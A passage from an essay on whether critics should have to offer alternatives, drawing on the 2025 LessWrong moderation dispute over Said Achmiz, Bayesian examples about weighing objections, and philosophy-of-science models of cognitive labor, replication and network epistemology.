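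This is a clear argument for the share version of the alternative requirement, and it works even if every objection is correct. But it depends on where the danger begins, and Sabien says only that the threshold is "pretty small". The evidence is mainly what authors told Vaniver, a longtime LessWrong member who later defended banning the forum's best-known critic. Several said that harsh comments were a big reason not to write for the forum, and the commenter they complained about most did not write posts himself. Authors would probably say this if the critics were doing harm, but some would also say it if the critics were right. Experiments on dissent in groups are better suited to telling these cases apart, because researchers can decide who disagrees.

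Sabien comes closest to demanding an alternative when comparing two ways a critic could use 3,300 words, either to show that one part of an essay is wrong or to suggest a replacement for that part. Sabien prefers the replacement because many ideas on LessWrong still need developing.

### The ban of August 2025

In August 2025 Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, banned Said Achmiz, a prolific commenter, for three years. In *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)*, Habryka (2025) says he had spent around a hundred hours in almost every one of the previous seven years trying to get Achmiz to comment differently. He explains the decision by describing two ways a community can go wrong.

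In the "sneer attractor", people mock things without saying exactly what is wrong with them. Each reader fills in their own complaint, so the group seems to agree when it does not. Because these people aren't building anything together, they don't need the criticism to be useful. In the "LinkedIn attractor", people protect one another's reputations by exchanging praise and keeping disputes private. Habryka gives the example of doctors at a hospital who band together to refuse a trial that would show which of them are most effective. The patients lose out and have no say in the arrangement.

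Habryka grants that Achmiz helped keep LessWrong from becoming like LinkedIn, but thinks Achmiz pushed it towards sneering. Part of Habryka's argument is that answering a critical comment well enough to satisfy readers takes longer than writing it. His best guess is about five times as long, though he gives no data. He says this imbalance is harmless where people trust one another. Where they don't, he compares it to a denial-of-service attack, which shuts down a website by flooding it with requests, and he thinks it works on good and bad authors alike.

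Habryka objected mainly to a pattern in which Achmiz seemed to accuse authors of something and then denied having done so, so the ban was not a simple application of the alternative requirement. Achmiz had also built quite a lot, including an alternative site for reading LessWrong, and Habryka says that this made him much slower to impose a ban. Habryka was giving credit for a contribution, which can be a reasonable policy, much as an employer might forgive a useful employee's bad manners. But building a website has no bearing on how much weight someone's objections to an essay on psychology deserve.

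### Does the effort ratio matter?

Zack Davis, a frequent LessWrong author and a friend of Achmiz, answered with a post of about 18,000 words, *Comment on “Banning Said Achmiz”* (Davis, 2026). Davis accepts that asking a question is usually easier than answering it, but denies that this is a problem. Checking something is often easier than producing it, so anyone who tries to understand other people's work will ask questions that are easier to ask than to answer. If a question exposes a real flaw, an honest author benefits, and if it is stupid, readers can vote it down. Davis therefore sees a determined critic as doing unpaid quality control.

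Davis's answer works only if authors can safely leave questions unanswered. Habryka thinks they can't, because readers take silence as an admission. He quotes a 2020 comment in which Achmiz wrote that an author who does not respond to a simple request for clarification should "be interpreted as ignorant". Davis replies that Achmiz explained the same day that the answer could come from someone else or in a later post. In 2023 Achmiz also told people to ignore comments they did not expect to be productive. Davis still defends inferring ignorance from silence, since an author who has no answer is more likely to stay silent.

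How strongly an author's silence suggests that they have no answer depends on how often they reply when they do have one. If they reply nine times in ten, silence is ten times as probable from an author without an answer, and readers should take it seriously. If they reply only one time in five, silence is just 1.25 times as probable from an author without an answer, and it means very little. A critic who asks more questions than anyone could answer therefore makes each silence less informative. The damage Habryka fears comes from readers who don't adjust for this, and neither he nor Davis has measured how many there are.

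### When it matters who wrote an objection

Before the ban, some users had complained that Achmiz criticised posts without writing many of his own. Habryka compared this to a coach who screams at the players but does not play. In July 2025 Davis replied that a critical comment is valuable because it alerts readers to an error, regardless of who wrote it. A commenter had recently corrected a mathematical mistake Davis had made. The correction would have been just as useful from someone who had never been to school, or from a program that had produced the same words by chance.

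Davis made an exception for cases where readers can't tell whether an objection is correct. Let C mean that it is correct, T its text, and A what the reader knows about its author. If the text is enough to settle the matter, then

P(C | T, A) = P(C | T),

and knowing the author adds nothing. Otherwise the reader has to start from how often people like the author are right, and update on an imperfect impression of the text. In terms of odds, Bayes' theorem gives

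odds after reading = odds before reading × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the reader's impression is if the objection is correct than if it is wrong.

Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of builders' objections are correct, compared with 30% of those from critics who don't build. On a quick read, a reader finds 80% of correct objections convincing and 40% of wrong ones, so finding an objection convincing doubles the odds that it is correct. For a builder's objection, the odds rise from 1.5 to 3, a probability of 75%. For a non-building critic's, they rise from about 0.43 to 0.86, or 46%. If the reader can instead run a decisive check that 99% of correct objections pass and only 1% of wrong ones do, passing multiplies the odds by 99, and the difference in probability between the two objections almost disappears.

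| Who made the objection | Before reading | After a convincing quick look | After passing a decisive check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builder | 60% | 75% | 99% |
| Non-building critic | 30% | 46% | 98% |

Effort matters when the original essay's author decides whether to reply. Suppose a proper answer takes fifty minutes and is worth a hundred minutes if the objection is correct, but nothing otherwise. A reply is then worthwhile only if the objection has at least an even chance of being correct. After a quick look, the author should answer the builder and ignore the non-building critic, even though that critic's objection has a 46% chance of being right. If a proper answer took only ten minutes, a 10% chance would be enough, and both objections would deserve one. In this example, the author has reason to treat the two critics differently only because checking takes so long.

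### Cheap objections and costly checks

Habryka replied to Davis in July 2025 that checking a criticism usually takes a lot of effort. Outside the most technical fields, he argued, a critical comment normally invites a long exchange, and people have to decide whether the critic is worth the time. Objections are easy to produce, often wrong and hard to evaluate, whereas good original work is hard to produce and, where people can measure performance, relatively easy to recognise. He therefore saw good work as strong evidence that someone is worth talking to, but did not think the same of a number of possibly good objections.

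Davis and Habryka both appeal to the difference between making and checking, and their claims are compatible. Davis says that checking an essay is easier than writing one, while Habryka says that checking an objection can be harder than making one. For example, a critic can write in a few seconds that a concept is too vague to be useful, but it takes several pages to show that it isn't.

Habryka allowed for exceptions such as computer security, where people can build a trusting community around criticism because they can check an attack by trying it. Many AI testers are in this position. If a tester publishes a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards, the developer can verify it by running it, whether or not the tester has ever trained a model. An argument that language models lack real understanding is far harder to check, and readers who can't evaluate it will ask who is making it.

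Whether a critic has written posts may still be the wrong test. One commenter asked why people could not judge critics by their other criticisms, which seems more direct. Davis thought that a specialised subject might be closed to outsiders, but that writing comments and writing posts on a general forum were much the same activity. He later defended Achmiz by pointing to a collection of Achmiz's best comments. Such a collection shows that a critic can be right, but readers would also need to see the criticisms that were wrong to work out how often the critic is right.

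Building an alternative also doesn't always make a critic more reliable. Someone who has worked on a problem probably knows better where the difficulties are, but a rival builder like LeCun also has a company that stands to benefit if people lose faith in language models. The 60% and 30% in the example could be reversed in some fields, and nobody in the LessWrong dispute produced figures for any field.

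### What the two sides dispute

Habryka and Davis disagree mainly about facts and downsides. Habryka did not claim that whether something is an error depends on who points it out. Davis, who did not claim that a forum should publish everything, is grateful that the moderators reject a great many worthless posts and admits that people have limited time.

Davis and Habryka disagree about how well readers can sort good objections from bad. Davis trusts them to vote down the bad ones. Habryka thinks readers rarely vote down a question or an opening criticism, even one that took little effort. He thinks most of them have left a few replies later, so the moderators and a handful of committed users decide the result. He says he does not look at the voting data and is not sure of this. If he is right, Davis's free quality control has no reliable way of discarding its mistakes.

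Another question is whether critics drive good authors away. Habryka had named several authors he thought Achmiz had discouraged, and Davis checked some of the names. The writer Scott Alexander said he had no direct opinion of Achmiz and didn't remember any personal experience with him, but was willing to trust Habryka's memory of a conversation from about 2019 in which Achmiz had come up. Jacob Falkovich, also on the list, had written in 2018 that his bad impression of Achmiz had "flipped entirely to become positive". Several others had complained publicly, but Davis found only one leading author, Sabien, for whom Achmiz was unambiguously a main reason not to post.

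This weakens Habryka's list, but the effect could still be large, because authors who leave quietly are hard to find. Habryka also says that he would have imposed the ban even if no prominent authors had complained. The comments under Davis's post are mixed. Jessica Taylor, a former alignment researcher, wrote that LessWrong had become less valuable to her over the past year, and that Achmiz had been far above average at specific criticism. Another user reported commenting more now that Achmiz was gone.

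Davis and Habryka also disagree about whether a milder remedy would have been enough. LessWrong already let established authors ban individual commenters from their own posts, and eight had banned Achmiz. Davis thinks this was enough, since it protected the authors who wanted protection and left everyone else free to read him. Habryka replies that Achmiz publicly criticised people who used the feature, which gave authors a reason not to use it. Davis considers that criticism legitimate. Some authors apparently did not know about the feature, so the moderators could have tried advertising it first.

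Vaniver, who sits on the board of the organisation behind LessWrong, thought that Davis and Achmiz gave no weight to certain social harms, while he and Habryka believed a forum had to consider them. Davis answered that the harm was not literally zero, but that people can learn to take criticism and a forum devoted to reasoning should expect them to. A forum could find out how many people would learn and how many would leave, but more data would not settle how much truth to give up to keep those people, because that is partly a matter of values.

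Anna Salamon, another longtime member, suggested three explanations for why arguments with Achmiz went so badly. People may have used their hurt feelings to protect favourite beliefs, in which case LessWrong lost something important by banning him. Or Achmiz may have crowded out useful discussions, and the ban was no great loss. She tentatively guessed that he picked out useful concepts that authors could not define and asked about them as a beginner would, and that the authors then tried to defend rough explanations as if they were definitions. Had he challenged the concepts openly, Salamon thought, the authors could have admitted they had no definition and carried on using them.

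### Specificity, effort and courtesy

Salamon's remedy, like most of what people on LessWrong wanted from Achmiz, would have required him only to state his objection more clearly, not to offer an alternative. For example, in 2018 he replied to a post by Benjamin Hoffman with two quotations from it and the word "Hm". Davis explains that in one quotation Hoffman complained that ordinary teaching had too little to do with students' lives, and in the other he held up the skills in time-travel and Robinson Crusoe stories as a model. Achmiz was suggesting that fiction is a poor guide to teaching real skills. A commenter on Davis's post proposed that Achmiz could have asked whether the argument fails because the stories are fiction, and what he was missing. That version makes the same objection more specifically and politely, still without offering a theory of teaching.

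Asking critics to be specific means asking them to say what is wrong, and this is the best protection against the sneer attractor. Asking them for effort is a separate demand. The moderators had warned Achmiz years earlier about expecting authors to do more explaining than he did himself. A critic can show effort by summarising the author's view fairly or by looking for an example before asking for one. Courtesy concerns how the critic treats the author, and it need not soften the objection. One commenter thought the manners of the early Royal Society made checking easier, because members could report that an experiment had failed without calling anyone a liar.

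Demands for specificity and courtesy address most of the harm that Habryka and Sabien describe. A specific objection takes longer to write and less time to answer, so the critic's effort is closer to the author's. Courtesy may keep some sensitive authors from leaving. Requiring an alternative would also discourage lazy objections, but it would silence many good ones too, especially in a field where a rival system can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Specificity and courtesy don't resolve Sabien's worry about status, because a community could still give too much credit to clear and polite people who never build. It can deal with that by giving builders more credit, without discounting anyone's objections.

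The demand for an alternative is easiest to defend as a request. During the July 2025 discussion, users also argued about *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how AI might develop. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, had encouraged critics to write their own scenarios. One user objected that nobody needs a rival scenario to point out that a curve in the original could have been drawn in many other ways. Another replied that detailed scenarios are scarce, and compared Kokotajlo to someone who finally repaints a neglected common room and hears complaints from people who never helped. The answer was that if the painter has also put in potted plants, someone who is allergic to them has a valid complaint and should not have to redecorate the room to make it. Kokotajlo could reasonably ask for more scenarios, since they would be useful to everyone, but the problem with the curve would remain even if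 nobody wrote one.

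## Dividing researchers among approaches, with and without critics

Sabien thinks a community can support only a few people who never build, but offers no way to work out how many. Philosophers of science have used mathematical models to study a closely related problem, which is how a field's researchers are divided among different approaches. They call this the division of cognitive labor. Their models show when a field gains from people who work on an unpopular approach and, with a small addition, when it gains from someone who doesn't work on any approach.

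### Kitcher's chemists

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagines a community of chemists who want to know the structure of a very important molecule. They can study X-ray photographs, or they can guess and build toy models. Everyone agrees that a chemist has a better chance with X-rays, so they all use X-rays, and they still have not solved the problem.

To say what went wrong, Kitcher gives each method a function p(n), the chance that it produces the answer if n people work on it. Later writers call this a success function. It starts at zero, rises as people join and levels off at a ceiling, which represents the method's prospects with unlimited effort. Kitcher assumes for simplicity that the two methods never both succeed. If there are N chemists, and n of them use X-rays, the community should choose n to maximise

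p₁(n) + p₂(N − n).

In one version of the model, each extra person adds less than the one before:

pᵢ(n) = pᵢ(1 − e^(−kn)),

where pᵢ is the method's ceiling and k measures how quickly it responds to extra people. The best number of people for the more promising method is then

n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k.

Some people should work on the less promising method whenever ln p₁ − ln p₂ is smaller than kN. This condition is more likely to hold if the field is large, the methods respond quickly to effort, or their prospects are similar.

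An illustration with invented figures makes this concrete. Approach A is viable with probability 0.6, approach B with probability 0.3, and neither with probability 0.1. If n researchers work on a viable approach, they succeed with probability 1 − 0.5ⁿ, so one researcher has a 50% chance and two have a 75% chance. Five researchers who all choose A succeed with probability 0.58. If three choose A and two choose B, the probability is

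0.6 × 0.875 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.75,

which is the best they can do. With four people already on A, a fifth would add only about 0.02 there, but 0.15 by starting on B.

If each researcher backs the approach most likely to succeed, they miss this split, because they all choose A, however crowded it gets. Kitcher did not define rationality as choosing whatever is best for the community, because he thought this an altruistic ideal that differs from the usual idea of rationality. He also found cases in which science had benefited from stubbornness. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists had apparently rigorous arguments that no force could move the continents. A few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, went on developing the theory of continental drift, and Kitcher thinks geology was better off for it. He says much the same of Joseph Priestley, who defended the phlogiston theory of burning long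 after most chemists had dropped it, even though Priestley was wrong.

### Prizes and the priority rule

Kitcher then supposes that the chemists care only about winning a prize. If a method succeeds, everyone using it has the same chance of the prize, so each person's chance is p(n)/n. A crowded method becomes less attractive, and some people leave it for the other one. When both methods respond quickly to effort, the numbers settle near

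n = p₁N / (p₁ + p₂).

In the illustration, four prize-seekers end up on A and one on B, and the community succeeds with probability 0.71. That is lower than the best split would achieve, but much higher than 0.58. Kitcher concludes that ambition can make a community more successful than a pure desire for truth would.

Ambition helps less when a method needs a critical mass of researchers to make progress, a case Kitcher models with an S-shaped function. Suppose a field has 100 researchers and two methods. Each method reaches its maximum probability of success, 0.5 for one and 0.4 for the other, once 20 people work on it. Any split that puts at least 20 people on each method gives the field a 0.9 probability of success. But if all 100 start on the better method, that probability is 0.5, and each researcher has a 0.5% chance of winning the prize. On Kitcher's formula, a researcher who switched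 alone would have a chance of about 0.3%, so nobody switches. If a laboratory of five switched together, each member would have a 1.25% chance. Kitcher therefore sees some value in laboratory directors who can take their whole group with them.

The priority rule in science gives the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, Strevens (2003) explains the rule as a way to allocate researchers among projects when a second success adds little to the first. He compares it with a scheme that rewards scientists for how much they raise their own project's chance of success, whether or not another project succeeds first. Both schemes divide researchers among projects, but the priority rule sends more of them to the stronger project.

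Another invented example shows why. Project A succeeds with probability 0.8 and project B, independently, with probability 0.4. When both succeed, each is equally likely to finish first. If every success earned a prize, A's expected prize would be twice B's. If only the first success earns one, A wins it with probability 0.64 and B with probability 0.24, so A's expected prize is about 2.7 times B's. The extra reward for joining A makes sense if a second success is worthless, because 40% of B's successes come second, compared with 20% of A's.

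Strevens later qualified this optimistic account in *Herding and the quest for credit* (2013), which examines ways the priority rule might fail to spread researchers well. *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor* (Viola, 2015) explains one of them. Many projects go years before anyone can measure their progress objectively, so other scientists have to judge it. Researchers then avoid projects their colleagues dislike, because the funding may stop before there are results to show. Someone building a rival approach to AI faces this risk as long as most of the people who judge new work are committed to the dominant approach.

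### What the researchers would have to know

To choose as Kitcher and Strevens describe, scientists need to know how many people are working on each project and how much one more person would help. In *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, Muldoon and Weisberg (2011) tested what happens when scientists lack this knowledge. They simulated 500 scientists choosing between an easier and a harder project, under the scheme that rewards contributions to a project's chance of success. They placed the scientists at random on a grid 35 units wide, and each could see only the choices of colleagues within a certain distance.

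Scientists divided themselves well when they could see everyone, which took a radius of about 24 units. Once the radius fell to 12, a majority chose the easier project, a serious misallocation for a community of that size. Below 7, nobody worked on the harder project. Scientists who saw only a few colleagues on the easier project thought it needed them more than it did.

Muldoon and Weisberg then let the scientists disagree about how easy the projects were, but kept their average opinion correct. Between 1% and 7% of the scientists ended up on the wrong project, rising to nearly 12% when one project was much easier than the other. With 500 scientists, the error was always towards the easier project. In a similar test, too many chose the project with the higher ceiling. The priority rule would attract even more people to that project, so Muldoon and Weisberg doubt that it divides researchers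 well in real fields.

They also question what a success function measures. Chemists who believed in phlogiston never had any chance of explaining chemical reactions, and the biologists who thought DNA carried heredity were right all along. A probability between zero and one can therefore only be a guess, and people in a field will often guess differently. In Kitcher's model everyone already knows the methods' prospects, so nobody can help by finding them out. But if researchers are guessing, a critic who improves their guesses may contribute more than an additional researcher, even without building anything.

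Muldoon and Weisberg also developed a model in which scientists know far less. Weisberg (2010), in *New Approaches to the Division of Cognitive Labor*, compares it to foraging. Each patch of an imaginary landscape stands for one way of investigating a topic, with its own questions, instruments, methods of analysis and background theories. The height of a patch represents the significance of what a competent scientist would learn there. Scientists know the height of the patches they have tried and some that their colleagues have tried, and have to explore to find out more.

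*Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg and Muldoon, 2009) compared three kinds of scientist on this landscape. Loners ignored their colleagues, followers were drawn to what others had already discovered, and mavericks avoided approaches that someone had already taken. Communities of followers did worse than communities of loners, and communities of mavericks did far better than either. Adding mavericks to a group of followers also made the followers more productive.

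Two papers corrected this result in 2015. Jason McKenzie Alexander, Johannes Himmelreich and Christopher Thompson identified errors behind the original conclusions and argued that deliberately looking for novelty is not necessarily the best strategy. Johanna Thoma pointed out that if mavericks always do best, everyone should be one, which leaves no reason to divide the labor. She blamed implausible assumptions about how the scientists search. In her own version, a mixture of explorers and followers benefited the community as long as scientists were flexible enough in choosing new topics and knew enough about work unlike their own. The landscape models therefore support going one's own way only under certain conditions. They also don't directly represent critics who build nothing, since a maverick who avoids a popular approach is still working on another one.

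### One of five researchers becomes a critic

Every researcher in these models develops one of the competing theories, and nobody has the job of only examining them. Kitcher does consider how a field might learn which of two theories is true, but the information comes from the people developing them. The question is settled when both theories have had a fair chance and researchers have solved the problems of only one.

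In the illustration with approaches A and B, one of the five researchers could stop building and examine A instead. If this critic learns nothing, the other four can reach at most 0.675, so the community loses 0.075 compared with having all five build.

If the critic settles whether A is viable, the other four can all work on A when it is viable and on B when it is not. When A is not viable, B is viable three times out of four. At least one of the approaches is therefore viable in 90% of cases. Four people working on a viable approach succeed with probability 0.9375, so the community succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.9375 ≈ 0.84.

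Let q be the probability that the critic settles the question. The community does at least as well with the critic as with a fifth builder if

0.844q + 0.675(1 − q) ≥ 0.75,

which means that q has to be at least about 44%. With ten people instead of five, the threshold is only about 26%.

| People in the field | Everyone builds | One critic, who learns nothing | One critic, who settles whether A is viable | Critic pays if decisive at least |
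|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.750 | 0.675 | 0.844 | 44% of the time |
| 10 | 0.872 | 0.863 | 0.898 | 26% of the time |

A community that enforced the strict version of the alternative requirement would send the critic back to work on an approach, and its results would never be better than those in the first column. This would be the right decision if the critic settled the question only one time in five.

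To apply the example to the share version, suppose that each critic in a group of ten researchers has an independent 30% chance of settling the question. One critic raises the community's chance of success from 0.872 to 0.873, but a second lowers it to 0.871. If each critic has a 50% chance, the chance of success is highest with three critics. Independence matters a great deal, because a second critic who repeats the first one's objection adds nothing and leaves one fewer builder. The share of critics that a field can support therefore depends on how often they find something out and how much their work overlaps.

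These calculations assume that the critic would otherwise have been a builder. That is true of an engineer who gives up engineering to write essays, but many critics of AI are philosophers, psychologists or journalists who would never have built an AI system. In the example, such a critic takes nobody away from A or B, so the community benefits even if the critic settles the question only occasionally.

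They also assume that a critic who has not settled the question admits it. Suppose instead that the critic always announces a verdict and the four builders always believe it. The verdict then has to be right about 89% of the time for the community to match five builders. If it is right 80% of the time, the community succeeds with probability 0.675, no better than with a critic who learned nothing and said so. Builders who took the critic's error rate into account and hedged would raise that probability to 0.72, still less than if the critic had built.

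### Diminishing returns, rivals and the cost of moving

The threshold is lower in the larger group because of diminishing returns. A fifth builder adds 0.075 to the chance of success, while a tenth adds only about 0.009, so a group of ten loses very little when one becomes a critic. The result could reverse if people were more useful together than apart. For example, if even a viable approach needed all five people in a field, a single critic would leave no chance of success. This may be a reason for a small start-up to want only builders, but it is a weak reason for AI as a whole, where so many people work on the dominant approach that losing one would hardly matter.

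Whether the critic helps the builders find the answer also depends on B. If A were the only approach, four builders would succeed with probability 0.56 whether or not the critic had examined it, compared with 0.58 for five builders. The critic could still save them wasted effort.

Someone therefore has to create B, but most of these models leave that work out. *A Unified Model of the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2014) criticises them for taking the rival theories as given, since a field has to divide its labor between creating new theories and developing old ones. It also cites the economists William Brock and Steven Durlauf, who found that when a theory gains support as more people work on it, a field can get stuck with an inferior one.

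Its own model starts with everyone working on one theory. A theory becomes more attractive as more people currently work on it, because they can specialise, and less attractive as past contributions pile up, because less is left to discover. Starting a new theory always has the same modest appeal, so people do it more often as the existing ones become less attractive. The field repeatedly concentrates on a theory and then leaves it. This is a good argument that a field needs some rival builders, but not that each critic should be one. In the example, five people who already have two approaches gain more from a decisive critic than from a fifth builder.

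Finally, the critic's value depends on builders being willing to switch approaches. Suppose the four builders have split evenly between A and B, and after a decisive finding only one of the two on the wrong approach switches. The community then succeeds with probability 0.79 instead of 0.84, and the critic has to be decisive at least 67% of the time to be as useful as another builder. If neither switches, the critic is never as useful as another builder.

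Viola thinks Kitcher's model makes it far too easy for researchers to switch approaches. Even a chemist skilled in both methods would probably need a few weeks to prepare the laboratory and read the latest papers, and learning a new kind of experiment can take months. Kuhn thought some scientists could never convert to a new paradigm. Viola concludes that those who want variety in a field should create it through training and hiring, instead of hoping researchers will switch later.

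Funders can also redirect a field, which gives critics someone else to persuade. Viola's example is the Human Brain Project, which the European Commission chose as one of two flagship research projects. It aimed to simulate a human brain on computers, starting from single neurons. Cognitive neuroscience mostly works in the other direction, from the brain's functions down to its cells. In July 2014 almost 800 scientists signed an open letter asking the Commission to reconsider how it allocated the money, so that cognitive neuroscience would not be squeezed out. Viola compares this to Kitcher's choice between toy models and traditional experiments, except that here the Commission made much of the choice. The signatories did not have to invent an alternative, since cognitive neuroscience already existed.

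Persuasion may help even when a critic has discovered nothing new. In the field of 100 researchers stuck on one method, everyone could already know that the other method was promising and still have no reason to switch on their own. A critic who persuaded 20 of them to switch together would raise the field's chance of success from 0.5 to 0.9.

### Who should do the replications

Replication is the best-studied part of testers' work. Romero (2017) argues in *Novelty vs. Replicability* that the priority rule discourages replication, and that this undermines Strevens's defence of the rule. Strevens supposes that the first success contributes all the value. But if the first result is false, the first team has contributed very little, and a second team that repeated the experiment would contribute something valuable by showing that the result was false.

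False or fragile results are common enough to matter. Romero cites a large project in psychology in which about 39% of published findings replicated. Scientists at the biotechnology company Amgen tried to repeat 53 landmark studies in cancer research, in some cases with help from the original researchers, and succeeded with 11%. The studies that failed to replicate had received about as many citations as those that held up. Yet direct replications, which repeat the original experiment as closely as possible, make up less than 1% of publications in the social sciences.

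One controversy shows how hard it can be to publish a replication. In 2011 the psychologist Daryl Bem published experiments in a leading journal that seemed to show that people remembered words better on a test if they practised them afterwards. Stuart Ritchie and colleagues repeated one of the experiments in three laboratories and found no such effect. The journal rejected their paper because it did not accept direct replications, whether or not they succeeded. It later published another team's failure to find the effect, but that paper also combined the results of earlier attempts, and Romero thinks this novelty probably helped it get published.

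Romero's *Who Should Do Replication Labor?* compares five ways of organising replication. Original researchers could repeat their own experiments, but they want the experiments to succeed, and Bem had already repeated his. Scientists who plan to build on a finding could replicate it, but they also want it to be true. Students could do replications as part of their training, though this would take up their time, and the original researchers might blame a failure on the students' incompetence. Groups of laboratories can produce convincing results, but one such project had 51 authors, who had to share whatever credit it earned.

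Romero prefers to create a separate profession of confirmation researchers. They would repeat experiments, reanalyse data, combine the results of many studies and criticise theories, and their careers would not depend on whether their results were positive. The proposal is mainly for laboratory experiments in the social sciences, but it would give some scientists a paid role in criticising theories without requiring them to produce new ones.

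Romero wants independent people mainly because anyone with a stake in the result may bias it, including people who would like the original finding to be false. This counts against demanding a rival system from AI's critics, since building one would give them a stake like LeCun's in AMI. Testers without a rival system can still have a stake. Romero notes that a failed replication brings credit mainly when the original finding was famous, which gives replicators a motive to discredit well-known results.

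Publishing more replications would not be enough to attract scientists to running them. Romero imagines that every prestigious journal starts to accept replications and nothing else changes. Hiring, promotion and grant committees would still prefer new discoveries, so a young scientist would still be wise to avoid replication. These committees impose something like the weight version of the alternative requirement, even if nobody in the field believes that a failed replication is less informative because whoever ran it has no replacement theory.

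## How minority views affect what a research community comes to believe

Kitcher's chemists know from the start how promising each method is, but real researchers have to learn this from their own and their colleagues' results, some of which won't replicate. Network epistemology is the study of how the pattern of communication in a group affects what it comes to believe, mostly using simulations. In its best-known models, a group of sensible people can abandon the better of two options, and a minority that keeps testing the better option can prevent this.

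### How a group gives up on the better option

In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, the philosopher Zollman imagines four medical researchers who know how often an old treatment works but not whether a new one is better or worse. Researchers A, B, C and D put the probability that the new treatment is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Each uses the treatment they think is better, so A and B stay with the old one while C and D try the new one. The new treatment is in fact better, but C and D each get an unlucky result, one that has a probability of 0.4 if the new treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse.

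All four hear about both results and update their beliefs by Bayes' theorem. Each result multiplies the odds that the new treatment is better by 0.4/0.6, or two thirds, so the two together multiply them by four ninths. D's odds fall from about 1.94 to 0.86, which is a probability of 0.46. The others' probabilities fall to 0.18, 0.30 and 0.32. Everyone now prefers the old treatment, and they learn nothing about the new one by using it, so if the new one is better, they never find out. In that case, C and D would both get these results 16% of the time.

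Everyone in the example reads the evidence correctly, but the group still fails because its members learn about the new treatment only by trying it, and they try only what currently looks best. If D had not heard about C's result, D's probability would have fallen only to about 0.56, so D would have kept using the new treatment and might have had better luck in the next round.

Statisticians call this kind of choice a bandit problem, after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. A gambler has several machines that pay out at unknown rates. To find out which is best, the gambler has to give up some pulls on the machine that seems best so far. Zollman's version, which has a network of gamblers, comes from the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal.

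### The bacteria that cause ulcers

*How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* (Wu and O'Connor, 2022) retells a case that Zollman used to illustrate the problem. In the early twentieth century, scientists disagreed about whether stomach acid or bacteria caused peptic ulcers. In 1954 Palmer, a prominent gastroenterologist, published a study of biopsies from more than 1,000 patients. He found no bacteria living in the stomach and blamed earlier sightings on contamination. Most researchers then dropped the bacterial theory and worked on controlling acid. A Greek doctor, John Lykoudis, began treating ulcers with antibiotics in 1958, reportedly with great success, but he could not publish his results and the authorities eventually fined him.

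At a 1978 conference, specialists widely reported that controlling stomach acid did not cure ulcers, because symptoms returned when patients stopped treatment. A year later, Robin Warren saw bacteria in a human stomach. He and Barry Marshall had trouble persuading their colleagues that the bacteria caused ulcers, and Marshall became so frustrated that he drank a solution of them, fell ill and cured himself with antibiotics. Other scientists eventually replicated their work, and Warren and Marshall won a Nobel Prize in 2005.

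Zollman thinks medicine might have corrected the error sooner if fewer people had read Palmer's study, or if more of them had stubbornly doubted it. This is plausible, but the case doesn't fit the model very well. In the model, a group reaches the wrong conclusion through bad luck, and more trials of the rejected option would probably correct it. Palmer's error was systematic because he used a Gram stain, which does not show this bacterium clearly. Another thousand biopsies with the same stain would probably have misled him again. Someone who knew about stains could have weakened the case against the bacterial theory without having a treatment to offer.

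### Sparse and dense networks

To find out how communication affects the risk of such mistakes, Zollman simulated groups in which researchers see only the results of colleagues they are linked to. In a ring, everyone is linked to two neighbours. A wheel adds links from one member to everybody else, and in a complete network everyone sees everyone's results. The new treatment is always better than the old one, but the researchers start with random beliefs. A simulation ends when they have all gone back to the old treatment or are all more than 99.99% sure that the new one is better.

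Over 10,000 simulations of each arrangement, the ring was the most reliable and the complete network the least. With ten researchers, an old treatment that works 50% of the time and a new one that works 50.1% of the time, a complete network settles on the better treatment in about 89% of simulations and a ring in about 97%. A run of bad results discourages everyone in a complete network at once, but it reaches only a few people in a ring, and the others go on testing. Zollman also compared a complete network of six people with the most reliable network of that size, at moments when only one person was still using the new treatment. That person was almost three times as likely to give up by the next round in the complete network.

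But good information also spreads slowly in a ring. Zollman tested every possible network of up to six people and found that the reliable ones tended to be slow. Four of the five most reliable six-person networks had so few links that removing any one link would have split the group in two. In the five fastest, all or nearly all pairs of people were linked. Which kind is better depends on how much harm a delay would do and how likely the group's first guess is to be right.

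### Stubborn researchers

Another way to protect a promising option is to have researchers who don't give it up easily. Zollman studied them in a second version of the model, which Rosenstock, Bruner and O’Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, also describe. Here the researchers are unsure about both treatments. For each treatment, a researcher keeps two numbers, α and β, which work like counts of past successes and failures, and expects a success rate of

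α / (α + β).

After T trials with S successes, the researcher adds S to α and T − S to β. Someone who starts with α and β both at 4 expects a success rate of 0.5, and after eight successes in twelve trials expects 12/20, or 0.6. High starting values represent stubbornness, since someone who starts with both at 50 also expects 0.5 but moves only to 58/112, or about 0.52, on the same evidence.

When the starting numbers lay between 0 and 4, the ring again did better than the complete network. Zollman then raised the upper limit into the thousands for groups of seven. At a limit of about 3,000, the choice of network made almost no difference. Above that, the complete network was best and the ring did worse than before. In the complete network, stubborn researchers could see everyone's results without abandoning an option too early. In a ring, they saw too little evidence to overcome their starting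 beliefs, and many groups still disagreed after 10,000 rounds of 1,000 trials per researcher.

A group can benefit from having few links between members or from having stubborn members, but with both it may never agree. Zollman therefore recommends transient diversity, a period in which a community tests several options before it settles on one. He suggests that if ulcer researchers had been both isolated and stubborn, they might still be debating what causes ulcers.

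### How narrow the effect is

Rosenstock and colleagues ran the model under a much wider range of conditions and found that sparse networks rarely help. In Zollman's version, the better treatment had a success rate of 50.1%, only one extra success in a thousand. With ten researchers who each ran 1,000 trials a round, raising that rate to 51% reduced the ring's advantage over the complete network to less than two percentage points, and at 52.5% and above the advantage disappeared. The advantage also shrank as the group grew. With 100 researchers, the ring found the better treatment 100% of the time and the complete network 99.12%, but the ring took an average of 1,977 rounds and the complete network 20.

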